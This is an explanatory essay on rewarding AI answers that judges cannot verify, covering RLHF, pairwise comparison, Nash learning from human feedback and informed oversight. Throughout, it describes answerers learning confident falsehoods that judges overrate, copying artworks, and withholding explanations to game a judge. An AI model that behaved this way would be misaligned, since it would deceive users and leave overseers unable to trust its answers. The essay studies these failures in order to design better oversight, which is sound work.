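# Incentives for judging AI answers that the judge cannot fully check

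## A judge who must reward answers it cannot check

Companies train language models, the programs behind chatbots, in stages. First the model learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), at this point it mostly reproduces the patterns in that writing, including harmful and biased ones. So developers add a stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers the model has written. The training procedure turns their choices into a numerical reward and adjusts the model to increase it.

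People often ask a model things they do not know, and the person judging its answers may not know either. If the judge rewards whichever answer sounds right, training favours answers that sound right, whether or not they are correct. Researchers in machine learning and economics have proposed reward rules meant to favour correct answers even when the judge cannot check them. Some of these rules change the model's reward, and others change the judge's.

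### One round of judging

Suppose engineers have written a 200-page inspection report on a road bridge. Someone gives a model the report and asks, "According to the report, can the bridge carry lorries?" The model produces two answers.

- Answer A: "Yes. The inspectors tested all eight supports and found every one sound."
- Answer B: "Not yet. The report clears the deck but leaves two supports undecided until divers have examined them."

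Answer B is correct, and the passage that confirms this is on page 140 of the report. A third party, the judge, has to pick the better answer. The judge has not read the report, which would take a day to read. Answer A is direct and complete, so the judge picks A. Training then makes the model slightly more likely to give answers like A and slightly less likely to give answers like B.

The answerer here is the model, though a human expert whose fee depends on the judge's choice would be in the same position. The judge can be a person or a second model standing in for one. The judge's choice is the verdict, and the information that would show the judge which answer is better, in this case the report, is the context. In the bridge example, the judge rewarded the false answer but may have worked with perfect care.

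*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways developers use verdicts. In direct preference optimization (DPO), developers train the answerer directly on the pairs and verdicts. In RLHF proper, they first train a separate reward model to predict verdicts, then use it to reward the answerer.

### From verdicts to a reward model

The extra model saves human time. Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), trained programs to play Atari games and move simulated robots. Such programs need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, far more than anyone can watch. They fitted a reward model to human comparisons covering less than 1% of what the programs did, then used it to score the rest.

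The usual way to connect scores with verdicts is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the predicted chance that a judge prefers A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

With scores of 2 for A and 1 for B, this comes to 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same result because only the gap between them matters. Training adjusts the scores to fit the judge's verdicts by reducing the total loss over those verdicts. Each verdict's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model had given it, which is 0.31 here if the judge picks A and 1.31 if the judge picks B.

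If 100 judges who have not read the report answer the bridge question and 73 of them pick A, the best-fitting gap is ln(73/27), or about 1, in favour of the false answer. Adding another thousand judges of the same kind would make that estimate more precise but would not correct it, because the formula describes what judges choose and reflects the truth only as far as they can recognise it.

Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes by assuming a 10% chance that a judge answers at random, however large the difference between the two options. Their judges watched clips of one to two seconds and took three to five seconds over each comparison. That can be enough to judge a simulated robot attempting a backflip, because the clip shows whether the robot turned over. It may not have been enough for the game Qbert, where the program trained on human verdicts never got past the first level.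 The researchers suspected that short clips of that game were confusing to judge.

### How laboratories collect and use comparisons

Comparisons of written answers take more work than that. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes NVIDIA's public collection of 40,476 pairs of answers. Seventeen models wrote the answers, and more than 6,400 people judged them. Three to five people independently scored each pair from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better) and justified their score in a sentence or two. The researchers averaged only the three closest scores, and dropped the pair if those three spanned more than two points. Judges of science questions needed a relevant degree, and judges of code needed experience in software engineering. All judges were allowed to search the web but not to use language models.

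*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes how NVIDIA then used this collection, with other data, to train the reward model for one of its own language models. The answerer writes 16 answers to each prompt. Comparing every pair would take 120 comparisons, so the developers arrange the answers in a ring and compare each one with the next, which takes 16. The reward model reads two answers, writes out their strengths and weaknesses, and gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5. It also ranks the pair on a six-point scale, which is used to break ties. An answer's basic reward is the average of its scores from its two comparisons. A few months later, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reported going back to comparing all pairs to get a better training signal.

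NVIDIA chose a reward model that writes out its reasoning, rather than a Bradley-Terry model, because earlier work had found that reasoning reward models generalise better and are harder to exploit. But training still penalises the model for every point by which its scores differ from the human labels. If the labellers shared a mistake, training would not penalise a model that reproduced it.

Some labels do not start with a judge. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a set of 82,000 pairs. The developers made some of them by leading a stronger model to write a bad answer, for instance with a slightly off-topic prompt, and pairing it with a good answer from a weaker model. Leading laboratories also still use human comparison. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic lists "preference selection" first among the jobs it gives to workers from data platforms.

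### Tasks with a checkable result and tasks without one

Some tasks don't need a judge because anyone can check the result. Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, the written version of a 2019 talk by the research organisation's founder, Andreas Stuhlmüller, gives the board game Go as an example. Winning at Go is very hard, but anyone can count the territory at the end and see who won. No such count can show whether someone has designed a great board game, and the designer has to work out what "great" means. Similarly, a bookseller can easily see whether a customer bought a book, but it is much harder to see whether the book will help them.

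Laboratories now treat tasks with verifiable answers differently from other tasks in training. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report on an open model, describes one set of rewards for tasks where a program or a specialised model can verify the answer, such as code, logic and science questions. For other tasks, a reward model compares each answer with a fixed reference answer and estimates how likely it is to be preferred. Other language models grade search tasks and report writing.

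An automatic check can cover less of a task than it appears to. One exercise in *Nemotron 3 Nano* asks the answerer to summarise a document in a prescribed data format. The answerer earns the reward if the format is exactly right, and the developers chose, for simplicity, not to reward the content, so a perfectly formatted summary of the wrong facts would pass. Another approach breaks quality into explicit criteria and has a model assess each one. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that this approach depends strongly on how good the assessing model is.

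*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) tested whether training on checkable tasks also improves performance on open-ended ones, varying the prompts and the source of the reward separately. Training on ordinary chat prompts with a reward model improved mathematics and code almost as much as training on checked mathematics problems did. But gains on open-ended tasks required a reward model, and with a verifier they levelled off whatever the prompts were. AI models graded the open-ended answers, so the measured gains depend on judgments that nobody could fully check. Even so, the results give developers who want better open-ended answers a reason to keep using judges.

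The bridge question fits neither category. It has a definite right answer that someone with the report and a free day could check, but the judge in the example has neither the report nor the time.

### What stops a judge from checking

Missing facts are the simplest obstacle, and Ought built its experiments around them. A judge had to decide whether Project Habakkuk, a British wartime plan for an aircraft carrier made of ice and wood pulp, could have worked, without reading the Wikipedia article on which the two answers were based. Giving the judge the article would remove this obstacle. To keep things simple, Ought began with questions like this one that have a right answer, and planned to move on to matters of preference.

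A lack of time or skill is harder to fix. A judge can see every line of a program and still miss the fault in it. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 people compared pairs of long research reports, picked one from each pair and typed the main reason for their choice. The reports included citations, but to check whether citations support the text, a judge has to open each one and, for a specialised subject, understand what it says.

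Sometimes the evidence needed to check an answer does not exist yet. Stuhlmüller points out that a donor who asks which health programme to fund may wait ten years or longer for the results, and may then find them hard to interpret. Reading or training cannot give today's judge those results, so the judge has to rely on the arguments for each recommendation. But the donor went to experts because they know more about such arguments.

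Ought's running example, whether to have laser eye surgery or keep wearing glasses, combines all of these. The HelpSteer3 judges would have skipped it, because their instructions excluded requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, along with anything that needed knowledge of events after July 2024. There are sensible reasons for such rules, but they leave little coverage of the questions on which users would most want a reliable answer.

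### Two incentive problems

In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, whose interests differ and whose work the principal cannot fully observe. Ought gives the example of donors who pay for cancer research. The donors want researchers to rule out dead ends quickly, and the researchers want that too, but they also want to publish papers, look impressive and advance their careers.

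In a judging round, the judge is the principal and the answerer is the agent. The user needs a correct answer, but the answerer is rewarded for winning the verdict. This matters even if the model doesn't want anything, because training makes the kinds of answers that win more common. If confident wrong answers beat hedged correct ones, the model learns to give more confident wrong answers. Since one answer's win is the other's loss, the round can also be read as a contest between the two.

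The judge is also an agent, whose principal is the company that pays for verdicts. Careful comparison is tiring, and the company sees only the verdict. Liu and colleagues expect that exhausted or underqualified judges will drift into random choices if nobody monitors them, even without bad intentions. Monitoring is difficult because two honest judges may prefer different answers. A fee per task gives judges another reason to hurry. Two contractors on a project for Anthropic's coding tool told Business Insider, as relayed by the Ukrainian site dev.ua, that they earned $280 per task for building prototypes and reviewing code, and that a task took about an hour.

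Judges can be inconsistent even when asked only for their own taste. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons, when random choices would have matched about half the time. The sample is small, and some people may have changed their minds, but a company that sees only one verdict cannot tell a change of mind from inattention.

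Careless judging can weaken the reward for a correct answer, while missing context can reverse it. Liu and colleagues model a careless verdict as a coin flip. Suppose a judge who has read the bridge report would choose answer B 90% of the time when paying attention, but pays attention to only 60% of comparisons. That judge picks B in 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74% of cases. The Bradley-Terry gap shrinks from about 2.2 to about 1.0, but it still favours the correct answer, and more verdicts would help. The 73 judges who chose A without the report pushed the gap the wrong way. The coin-flip model may also understate the harm from careless judging. A judge who saves effort by always choosing the longer or more confident answer gives the answerer a pattern to learn, so the second incentive problem makes the first worse.

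Audits and bonuses can make a judge more careful, but they cannot give the judge the information on page 140. Ought states a more demanding goal for answerers, which is that experts who care only about their score should be as helpful as experts who care about the person asking. In the bridge example, an answerer that pursues only reward should do best by giving answer B, even though the judge has not read the report. Ought proposes having the judge work through simpler subquestions.

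The assumption about motives is deliberately pessimistic. If a rule works for an expert with no goodwill, designers can use it without finding out how much goodwill an expert has, and they can apply it to both people and models. Stuhlmüller called the assumption a good starting point but expected that designers would eventually have to assume more about their experts.

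## Rewarding answers by comparison

A developer could ask the judge to mark each answer out of 100 and use the mark as the reward. The marks would have to be sensitive, because an answerer gains nothing from an improvement too small to change its mark. They would also have to be consistent, because a judge who gives the same answer 71 one day and 74 another changes the reward by more than many real improvements would. It is harder to mark consistently when the judge tries to record finer differences.

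### Why judges compare answers instead of scoring them

Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 work on Atari games, uses a cup of coffee to illustrate the problem. A judge who wants to know whether drinking it would be good for Alice estimates how happy she will be in a year if she drinks it and how happy if she doesn't, then subtracts one from the other. Both estimates are very uncertain because they depend on her health, her job and everything else that may happen to her, while the coffee has almost no effect.

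Suppose the coffee is worth one point on a 100-point scale and each estimate has a typical error of ten points. If the two errors are independent, the difference between the estimates has a typical error of about 14 points, and the judge correctly tells whether the coffee helps only about 53% of the time. A judge who asks directly what difference the coffee makes can ignore everything the coffee doesn't change. If that cuts the typical error to one point, the judge is right about 84% of the time. Comparing helps only as far as it reduces the error, so it does little for a judge who has no idea what coffee does. A forum post, *Estimates vs. head-to-head comparisons*, argues more generally that estimating the value of each option and taking the higher is not always the best way to choose.

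Experiments with people give this idea qualified support. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) gave workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a variety of judging tasks. Comparisons were less noisy than scores and usually faster to collect, but each typically carried less information, since it shows which option is better but not by how much. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) shows that, with the same number of measurements, comparisons give the smaller error if they are sufficiently less noisy than scores. The required difference depends on the noise level and on how widely the options vary in quality, but not on the number of options.

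Model judges have their own problems with scoring. *QUEST* (2026), a system that writes research reports, first used a model to mark each report against separate criteria. About half the reports scored close to the maximum, so the scores did little to distinguish good reports from bad ones. *ArenaRL* (2026) describes a problem that appears later in training, when an answerer's attempts at a task become similar. Common training methods rescale the scores within a group of answers by subtracting the mean and dividing by the spread. Scores of 7.9, 8, 8 and 8.1 then produce the same training signal as scores of 4, 6, 6 and 8, even if the small differences in the first group are only noise.

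Estimates of how much comparison helps vary widely. *Elo-Evolve* (2026) reports 4.5 times less noise in comparisons than in scores, although the judge chose the better answer only 55.1% of the time when the gap in quality was smallest. *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026) found a much smaller benefit in predicting people's ratings. Rankings built from GPT-5.4's comparisons agreed with the human ratings on 70.1% of pairs, compared with 68.3% for rankings built from its scores.

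### A verdict as a payoff in a game

Let C(a, b) be the judge's verdict on answers a and b, a number between −1 and 1. It is positive if the judge prefers a and negative if the judge prefers b. Its size can show how strong the preference is, or the judge can simply choose between +1 and −1. If the judge chooses between +1 and −1 and prefers a 60% of the time, the average C(a, b) is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

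Swapping the two answers should only change the sign of the score C, so that C(a, b) = −C(b, a). Judges break this rule when they favour whichever answer they read first. A developer can correct for this by having the judge compare the answers in both orders and using half the difference, (C(a, b) − C(b, a)) / 2, which is zero for a judge who picks the first answer both times. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) describes a training method that judges every pair in both orders and excludes ties.

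To train an answerer this way, the developer has it write two answers, a and b, to the same question. Training makes a more likely if C(a, b) is positive and less likely if it is negative. Training must treat b as fixed during this step. One answer's win is the other's loss, so C(a, b) always averages zero over pairs from the same model, and an adjustment that counted both sides would cancel out.

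The model usually writes more than two answers to a prompt. One method, which *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) uses as a baseline, compares every pair of answers and rewards each answer by the share of its comparisons that it wins. Comparing the model's answers with each other also keeps them evenly matched. When the QUEST developers compared their model's reports with those of a stronger model, the judge marked nearly all of their model's reports as losses. Every report then earned about zero, so the rewards could not be used to favor better reports in training.

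The procedure amounts to a game in which two players each submit an answer. One receives C(a, b) and the other receives C(b, a), so the two payoffs sum to zero. The answerer plays both sides. Suppose training converges, meaning that it stops changing how often the answerer gives each answer. Then no answer can earn more on average against the current mix of answers than the mix itself does. If one could, training would still be making it more common. The mix is therefore a best reply to itself, so neither player can gain by changing alone, which is the definition of a minimax equilibrium. A large model may also stop where only a big change would help, so the argument rules out only improvements that training can find.

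Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that one learner is enough. They begin with two identical learners playing each other. Because C(a, b) = −C(b, a), both receive the same rewards, make the same update and remain identical in every round, so the second is redundant. The average of the learner's mixes over all rounds approaches a minimax equilibrium if the learner has "no regret", meaning that any shortfall between its average reward and what the best single answer would have earned shrinks toward zero over a long run.

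If a judge's verdict on two answers is always the difference between their scores, C(a, b) = V(a) − V(b), the equilibrium is to give the answer with the highest score. Rewarding answers by comparison then has the same goal as rewarding them by score. The goals differ when no set of scores fits the verdicts.

### Answers that beat one another in a cycle

Suppose someone asks a model what to cook for dinner, and the judges fall into three groups of equal size. The first group likes curry best, then soup, then an omelette. The second prefers soup, then an omelette, then curry, and the third prefers an omelette, then curry, then soup. Each group is consistent, but two-thirds of all the judges prefer curry to soup, two-thirds prefer soup to an omelette, and two-thirds prefer an omelette to curry. A fourth suggestion, dry toast, loses to each of the others nine times in ten. The table gives the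 percentage of comparisons in which the row's answer beats the column's.

| | Curry | Soup | Omelette | Toast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curry | 50 | 67 | 33 | 90 |
| Soup | 33 | 50 | 67 | 90 |
| Omelette | 67 | 33 | 50 | 90 |
| Toast | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 |

An answerer that always suggested curry would lose to one that always suggested an omelette. At the equilibrium, the answerer suggests curry, soup and an omelette a third of the time each, and never suggests toast. Against this mix, each of the three dinners wins half its comparisons and toast wins a tenth, so the answerer cannot do better by changing its strategy.

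A Bradley-Terry model gives each dinner a single score. If judges compare every pair equally often, the best fit gives curry, soup and omelette the same score and puts toast ln(9), or about 2.2, below them. The model correctly predicts how often toast loses, but it predicts 50% for each pair in the cycle, when the true figure is 67%. Because the top three are tied, training an answerer on these scores doesn't favor any particular mix of them, and a few chance verdicts can break the tie.

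Small changes in the mix of judges can also have large effects. Suppose the first group shrinks to 30% and the other two grow to 35% each. The omelette now has the highest Bradley-Terry score, so an answerer that maximises the score always suggests an omelette, although soup beats it 65% of the time. The equilibrium moves only slightly, to 30% curry, 40% soup and 30% omelette. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) use a similar example to argue that the equilibrium better respects the variety of human preferences. They also point out that Bradley-Terry scores depend on which answers the developer compared. If most of the comparisons in the original example were between curry and soup, curry would have the highest score.

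Variety is useful in dinner suggestions but much less so in answers to factual questions, such as those about a bridge. If judges' verdicts on three incompatible factual claims formed a cycle, the answerer would learn to give each claim a third of the time, even though at most one could be true.

Researchers have measured cycles mostly in model judges. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found inconsistent triples in 10.8% of cases with a small Llama 3 model. On long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Some of these cycles may come from careless or biased judging rather than a real conflict of values. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) compared 20 models and found that more capable ones had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67. It also found that a strong bias towards one position made cycles more likely. *Multiple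 latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) treats a model's cycles as a mixture of several consistent rankings, like those of the three groups of diners.

Better judges may therefore make cycles rarer, but having an answerer compete with itself tends to make them more common again. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts generally became less consistent as the models it compared became closer in quality, and an answerer competing with itself always faces an opponent of nearly equal quality.

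### How a 60% preference becomes a habit

The theory handles cycles best. The bridge question is simpler, but the result is worse. Suppose judges who have not read the inspection report prefer answer A, the confident falsehood, to answer B, the hedged truth, 60% of the time. The average of C(A, B) is then 0.2.

Suppose the answerer gives A a fraction q of the time and B otherwise, and its answers are compared with each other. A ties with A and gains 0.2 against B, so its average reward is 0.2 × (1 − q). B ties with B and loses 0.2 to A, so its average reward is −0.2 × q. A's average reward is 0.2 higher whatever q is, so every round of training favours A. The only equilibrium is q = 1, where the answerer always gives the falsehood.

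This can happen quickly. One standard update rule multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(step size × reward) and then rescales. With a step size of 0.1, the odds of A against B grow by about 2% a round. A model that starts by giving each answer half the time gives A 88% of the time after 100 rounds and 99.3% after 250, even though two in five judges preferred B, the true answer.

Scores would not prevent this. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the same verdicts scores A about 0.4 above B, so an answerer that maximises the score also gives A every time. A 51% preference for A would lead to the same equilibrium, but more slowly. This happens because training favours the answer that wins most often, even though judges' verdicts vary.

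Recording the strength of each verdict could change the result. If the 60% who choose A prefer it weakly (0.5) and the 40% who choose B prefer it strongly (−1), the average is 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, and the equilibrium is to give the truth every time. This works if the judges who choose B have noticed something the others missed, but it fails if a confident answer also makes judges more confident in choosing it.

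Developers usually also penalise the answerer for moving away from the model it started as. The penalty is a coefficient, τ, times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the two models' probabilities for each answer diverge. In the version of the game that Munos and colleagues use, the payoff is the chance of winning minus this penalty. For the bridge question, the odds of A against B at equilibrium are the starting odds times e^(0.1/τ). From even odds, the answerer gives the falsehood 73% of the time if τ is 0.1, and more than 99.99% of the time if τ is 0.01. A stronger penalty makes the falsehood less frequent, but it would do the same, by just as much, to a true answer that judges preferred 60% of the time.

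That second case is the argument for the method. If judges pick the true answer 60% of the time, the model gives the true answer every time at the unpenalised equilibrium, so it becomes more reliable than any of its judges. The result on each question depends on whether the judges are right more than half the time. For the bridge question, that depends on whether they have read page 140.

### What the equilibrium guarantees

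At equilibrium, if the answerer gives an answer x, no alternative y does better than x against every answer in the answerer's mix. Such a y would earn more than x against the whole mix, and training would replace x with y. In the dinner example, curry stays in the mix even though an omelette beats it, because curry does better against soup than an omelette does. Toast drops out because curry does better than toast against everything.

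But "does better" here refers only to the judge's verdicts. On the bridge question, answer A satisfies the guarantee and answer B does not. The definition of the game doesn't involve the report, so a perfect solution to the game can still be a false answer.

The guarantee also covers only alternatives that the answerer tries. A better answer that the model almost never writes will almost never be compared. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) show that this can make standard methods, which explore only by updating the model, perform very poorly. In the worst case, their losses grow exponentially as the KL penalty weakens. The researchers propose a method that explores deliberately and prove that it removes the exponential growth. This method could help a model discover a clear, well-supported version of answer B, but the judge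 would still have to prefer it.

### Nash learning from human feedback

In 2023, Munos and colleagues turned the game into Nash learning from human feedback, a method for training language models. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. In a zero-sum game, it is the same as a minimax equilibrium. The method replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two answers and predicts the chance that a person would prefer the first. Because the preference model doesn't have to score each answer with a single number, it can represent a cycle of preferences. In training, the answerer writes one answer and an opponent writes another. The answerer's reward is its predicted chance of winning minus the KL penalty.

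The choice of opponent affects whether training converges. An answerer that plays only against its current self can cycle from curry to omelette to soup and back to curry. The average over all rounds may still approach the equilibrium, but using it would require a developer to store and run many past models. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) gives this as a reason to require that the final model itself be close to equilibrium.

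Munos and colleagues' solution, Nash-MD, uses an opponent partway between the current model and the starting one. They prove that the final model approaches the equilibrium of the penalised game, with an error that shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of rounds. The proof covers a simplified setting in which the learner adjusts the probability of each answer directly, which is possible with four dinners but not with every possible paragraph. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the penalty also ensures that the game has exactly one equilibrium.

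The researchers tested Nash-MD on summarising text, with PaLM 2, a large Google model, as the final judge. Against a model trained by ordinary RLHF, the best version of Nash-MD won 59.8% of comparisons, plain self-play won 48.9%, and a model trained only to beat the fixed starting model won 14.8%. The researchers warn that the 59.8% result is not a fair test of Nash-MD against RLHF, because the preference model and the reward model may have differed in quality. The gap between 59.8% and 14.8% is more informative, because those two models had different training opponents but the same preference model and training settings.

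Swamy and colleagues took a simpler route at about the same time, rewarding each new attempt by its win rate against the learner's recent attempts, typically ten of them. When preferences cycled among three options, the learner found the equilibrium almost exactly. On simulated robots, it also tolerated more random errors in the verdicts than a method with a reward model did. A program generated these verdicts and reversed some at random, so the errors were more like those of a tired judge than those of a misinformed one.

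### Later methods and their results

Later work has focused on making the training stable and reducing the computation it needs. In *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) found that plain self-play can become unstable when the KL penalty is weak. Their method, Nash Prox, adds a second penalty for moving away from a running average of the model's recent versions. On Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, Nash Prox won 56.3% of comparisons against Online IPO, a plain self-play method, and 53.4% against Online DPO, a version of direct preference optimization that collects new verdicts as the model changes.

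Online DPO is not designed to find the equilibrium of this game, yet it beat plain self-play with 52.8%. Stable training evidently mattered more in this test than having the right goal in theory. The researchers left out Nash-MD because they estimated that each configuration would take about 1,000 GPU hours.

Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) independently rebuilt another successor, Direct Nash Optimization, in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*. In theory, this method rewards each answer by its expected win rate against the current model. Estimating that rate takes many comparisons, so the practical version uses scores instead. For each prompt, the answerer writes five answers, and GPT-4o scores them side by side with its own answer, from 0 to 6. The developers pair high-scoring answers with clearly lower-scoring ones and train the answerer on the pairs. The researchers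 note that this version does not inherit the theory's guarantees.

After three rounds, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3%, and a Mistral model's rose from 6.8% to 18.4%. The Llama model's answers grew from an average of 2,237 characters to 3,786, and the Mistral model's from 1,375 to 7,506. Each result comes from a single training run. GPT-4o wrote the example answers, scored the training data, and was both judge and opponent in the final test. In a separate set of Llama runs, variants of the method, including one that left out GPT-4o's answers, did 6 to 10 points worse. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from a stronger model's examples rather than from the game.

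The results for Nash-MD, Nash Prox and Direct Nash Optimization on language models are all win rates judged by another model. Training on the bridge question would also raise the win rate, even though it would make the answerer less truthful. If judges prefer the falsehood 60% of the time, an answerer that used to give it half the time and now always gives it will win 55% of comparisons against its earlier version.

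## What answerers learn when the judge lacks context

Training pushed the answerer towards the false answer about the bridge because the judges consistently made the same mistake. Judges who had chosen at random would not have pushed it towards either answer. The harm an uninformed judge does depends largely on whether the answerer can predict the judge's mistakes.

### When the judge's estimate can stand in for quality

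Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an article on a website about mathematics and AI alignment, states the condition formally. Let U(y) be the true quality of an answer y, and B(y) the reward the judge gives it. The answerer picks the y with the highest expected B(y), given everything it knows. That expectation has two parts:

E[B(y)] = E[U(y)] + E[B(y) − U(y)].

The second part is the error the answerer expects the judge to make. If this error is the same for every answer, the answer with the highest expected reward also has the highest expected quality. If the error varies between answers, the reward favours those the judge overrates.

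Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1, answer A about the bridge is worth 0, and answer B is worth 1. Judges who haven't read the report give A 0.7 and B 0.5 on average, so they overrate A by 0.7 and underrate B by 0.5. Together, these errors favor A by 1.2, which is more than B's true lead of 1, so A scores higher. Now suppose a judge has read the report, but their mood randomly raises or lowers each score by up to 0.3. The answerer can't predict the judge's mood, so the expected error is zero for both answers and B scores higher. This judge's errors only slow training down.

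Christiano suggests a similar standard, in which a reward need not capture people's preferences perfectly as long as the answerer cannot tell which of two equally rewarded answers people would really prefer. The same judge may therefore be good enough for a weak answerer but not for a strong one. For a trained model, "can tell" has to include any pattern that training has found in past verdicts, even if the model never has a thought like "the judge will not check page 140".

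### Informed oversight

Informed oversight means the judge can find out everything the answerer knows about how good its answer is. Such a judge can correct any error the answerer could have foreseen. The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of alignment research, describes a more ambitious condition called universality, under which an agent knows everything that any other agent could know. Informed oversight requires the judge to match only one answerer's knowledge, and only about the answer in question.

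Christiano gives the example of a model trained to produce original art. The judge sees the painting but doesn't know which paintings the model drew on, so a close copy of an obscure work can be rewarded as highly as an original. Even a judge who paints better than the model has this problem. To rule out copying, the judge would have to compare the painting with every picture the model had access to, while the model needed only one to copy. If the model looks pictures up in an external memory, the judge can check which ones it opened. If it memorised the picture in training, the information is in the model's weights, and the judge would need new techniques to recover it.

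Arbital gives cleaner examples of a clever judge failing. In one, an answerer solves a Sudoku that has many solutions and shows the judge only part of its solution. The judge can solve the puzzle faster than the answerer, but most of the judge's solutions won't match that part, so it can't tell whether the part belongs to any full solution. The answerer can easily fix this by showing the rest of the grid.

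Another example uses SHA-256, a function that turns any text into a 256-bit string and that nobody knows a practical way to reverse. If the judge asks for a string made from a text beginning with 111, the answerer can prove that its string qualifies by revealing the text. If the judge asks for a string that does *not* come from a short text beginning with 111, an honest answerer can generate random bits, but there is no short proof that they qualify. A cheat can submit an equally random-looking string made from such a text and hide the text, which is the short proof that the string is bad.

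Plagiarism resembles this last case. Showing the source proves that a painting is a copy, but no document can prove that an original painting has no source. A comment on Arbital's page raises the question of how a judge can get an answerer to reveal the arguments against its own answer, since realistic questions have arguments on both sides. In the bridge example, the argument against answer A is on page 140, and an answerer that wants A to win has no reason to quote it.

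One response is to let the judge inspect the answerer's thoughts as well as its answer. Arbital objects that this assumes a lot of the judge, who would have to understand how the answerer's mind is built and work that out again for each new design. Inspection also works best if the answerer plans its deception. But training may instead have favoured a style of reasoning that produces answers judges overrate, even though the reasoning contains no thoughts about the judge.

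### Paying for explanations

Christiano also raised the possibility of rewarding the answerer for information. Saunders describes this scheme and its main weakness in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*. The answerer chooses an action and an explanation, and its reward is the judge's rating plus a bonus for how informative the explanation is. If a good explanation would lower the rating, the answerer can increase its reward by taking an action that looks good and withholding the explanation, or by choosing an action because it can be explained well, whether or not the action is good.

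A bonus for informing the judge can be hard to set, as an invented example shows. Suppose the judge rates an original painting 6 out of 10 and a skilful copy 8, but would rate the copy 2 after learning its source. Explaining the original gives the judge one unit of information, and revealing the copy's source gives three. With a bonus of one point per unit, the original with its explanation earns 7, the copy with its source earns 5, and the copy without an explanation earns 8, so the answerer copies and says nothing. With a bonus of three points per unit, the totals are 9, 11 and 8, so the answerer copies and reveals the source. At two points per unit all three earn 8, and no other bonus makes the original the best choice either.

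A bonus can work with other numbers. If revealing the source gave only two units of information, any bonus between two and four points would make the original win. But to choose that bonus, the developer would have to know how informative revealing the source is, and a developer who knew that much about plagiarism might not need the scheme.

To fix this, Saunders lets the judge learn over time. The judge rates each action before reading its explanation, but with all earlier explanations in mind, and gives the bonus only for new information. An answerer that finds a deceptive trick gets the most reward by using it and explaining it immediately, because it then receives both a high rating and the bonus. The second time, the judge recognises the trick and already knows the explanation, so both receive little reward. Training treats each action as a separate episode, so the answerer gains nothing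 by saving an explanation for later.

Saunders lists several difficulties with the scheme. Each kind of explanation earns a high reward only once, which leaves the answerer little to learn from. An answerer may be able to use a trick well before it can explain it, and until then the judge has no way to notice. The scheme also fails for tricks whose explanations don't carry over to new cases. For example, telling the judge which painting was copied exposes that copy, but it doesn't help much with the next one unless the judge also learns how to search for sources. *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, a separate proposal by Saunders, proposes deterring concealment through the chance that the judge will detect it.

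### Picking the best of 100 answers

The harm from a flawed score depends on how strongly training selects on it. Suppose a model writes 100 answers whose quality follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A perfect judge would pick the best answer, whose quality averages about 2.51.

Now let the judge's score be the true quality plus an independent error with the same spread. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, so the top score averages 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55. Quality and error vary equally, so the chosen answer has an expected quality of about 1.77, and the judge overrates it by about 1.77 on average. Choosing the top score produces this bias, because an answer is more likely to come first if the judge has overrated it. The bias appears even though the judge favoured no kind of answer and its errors averaged zero over the 100 answers.

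For an error with standard deviation s, the expected quality of the chosen answer is 2.51 / √(1 + s²). That gives 2.24 when s is 0.5, 1.12 when s is 2 and 0.49 when s is 5. When s is 5, the winner's score averages 12.8, so a developer who looked only at scores would think the answer was exceptional, although its expected quality is only about half a standard deviation above average.

These figures assume that large errors are very rare, as they are on a bell curve. A judge might instead be exactly right about 99% of answers, overrate 1 in 200 by 10 points and underrate another 1 in 200 by 10. The error still has a standard deviation of 1 but much fatter tails. The table gives the expected quality of the top-scored answer for each kind of judge.

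| Answers judged | Perfect judge | Bell-curve error | Rare large error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 1.46 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 1.57 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 1.10 |

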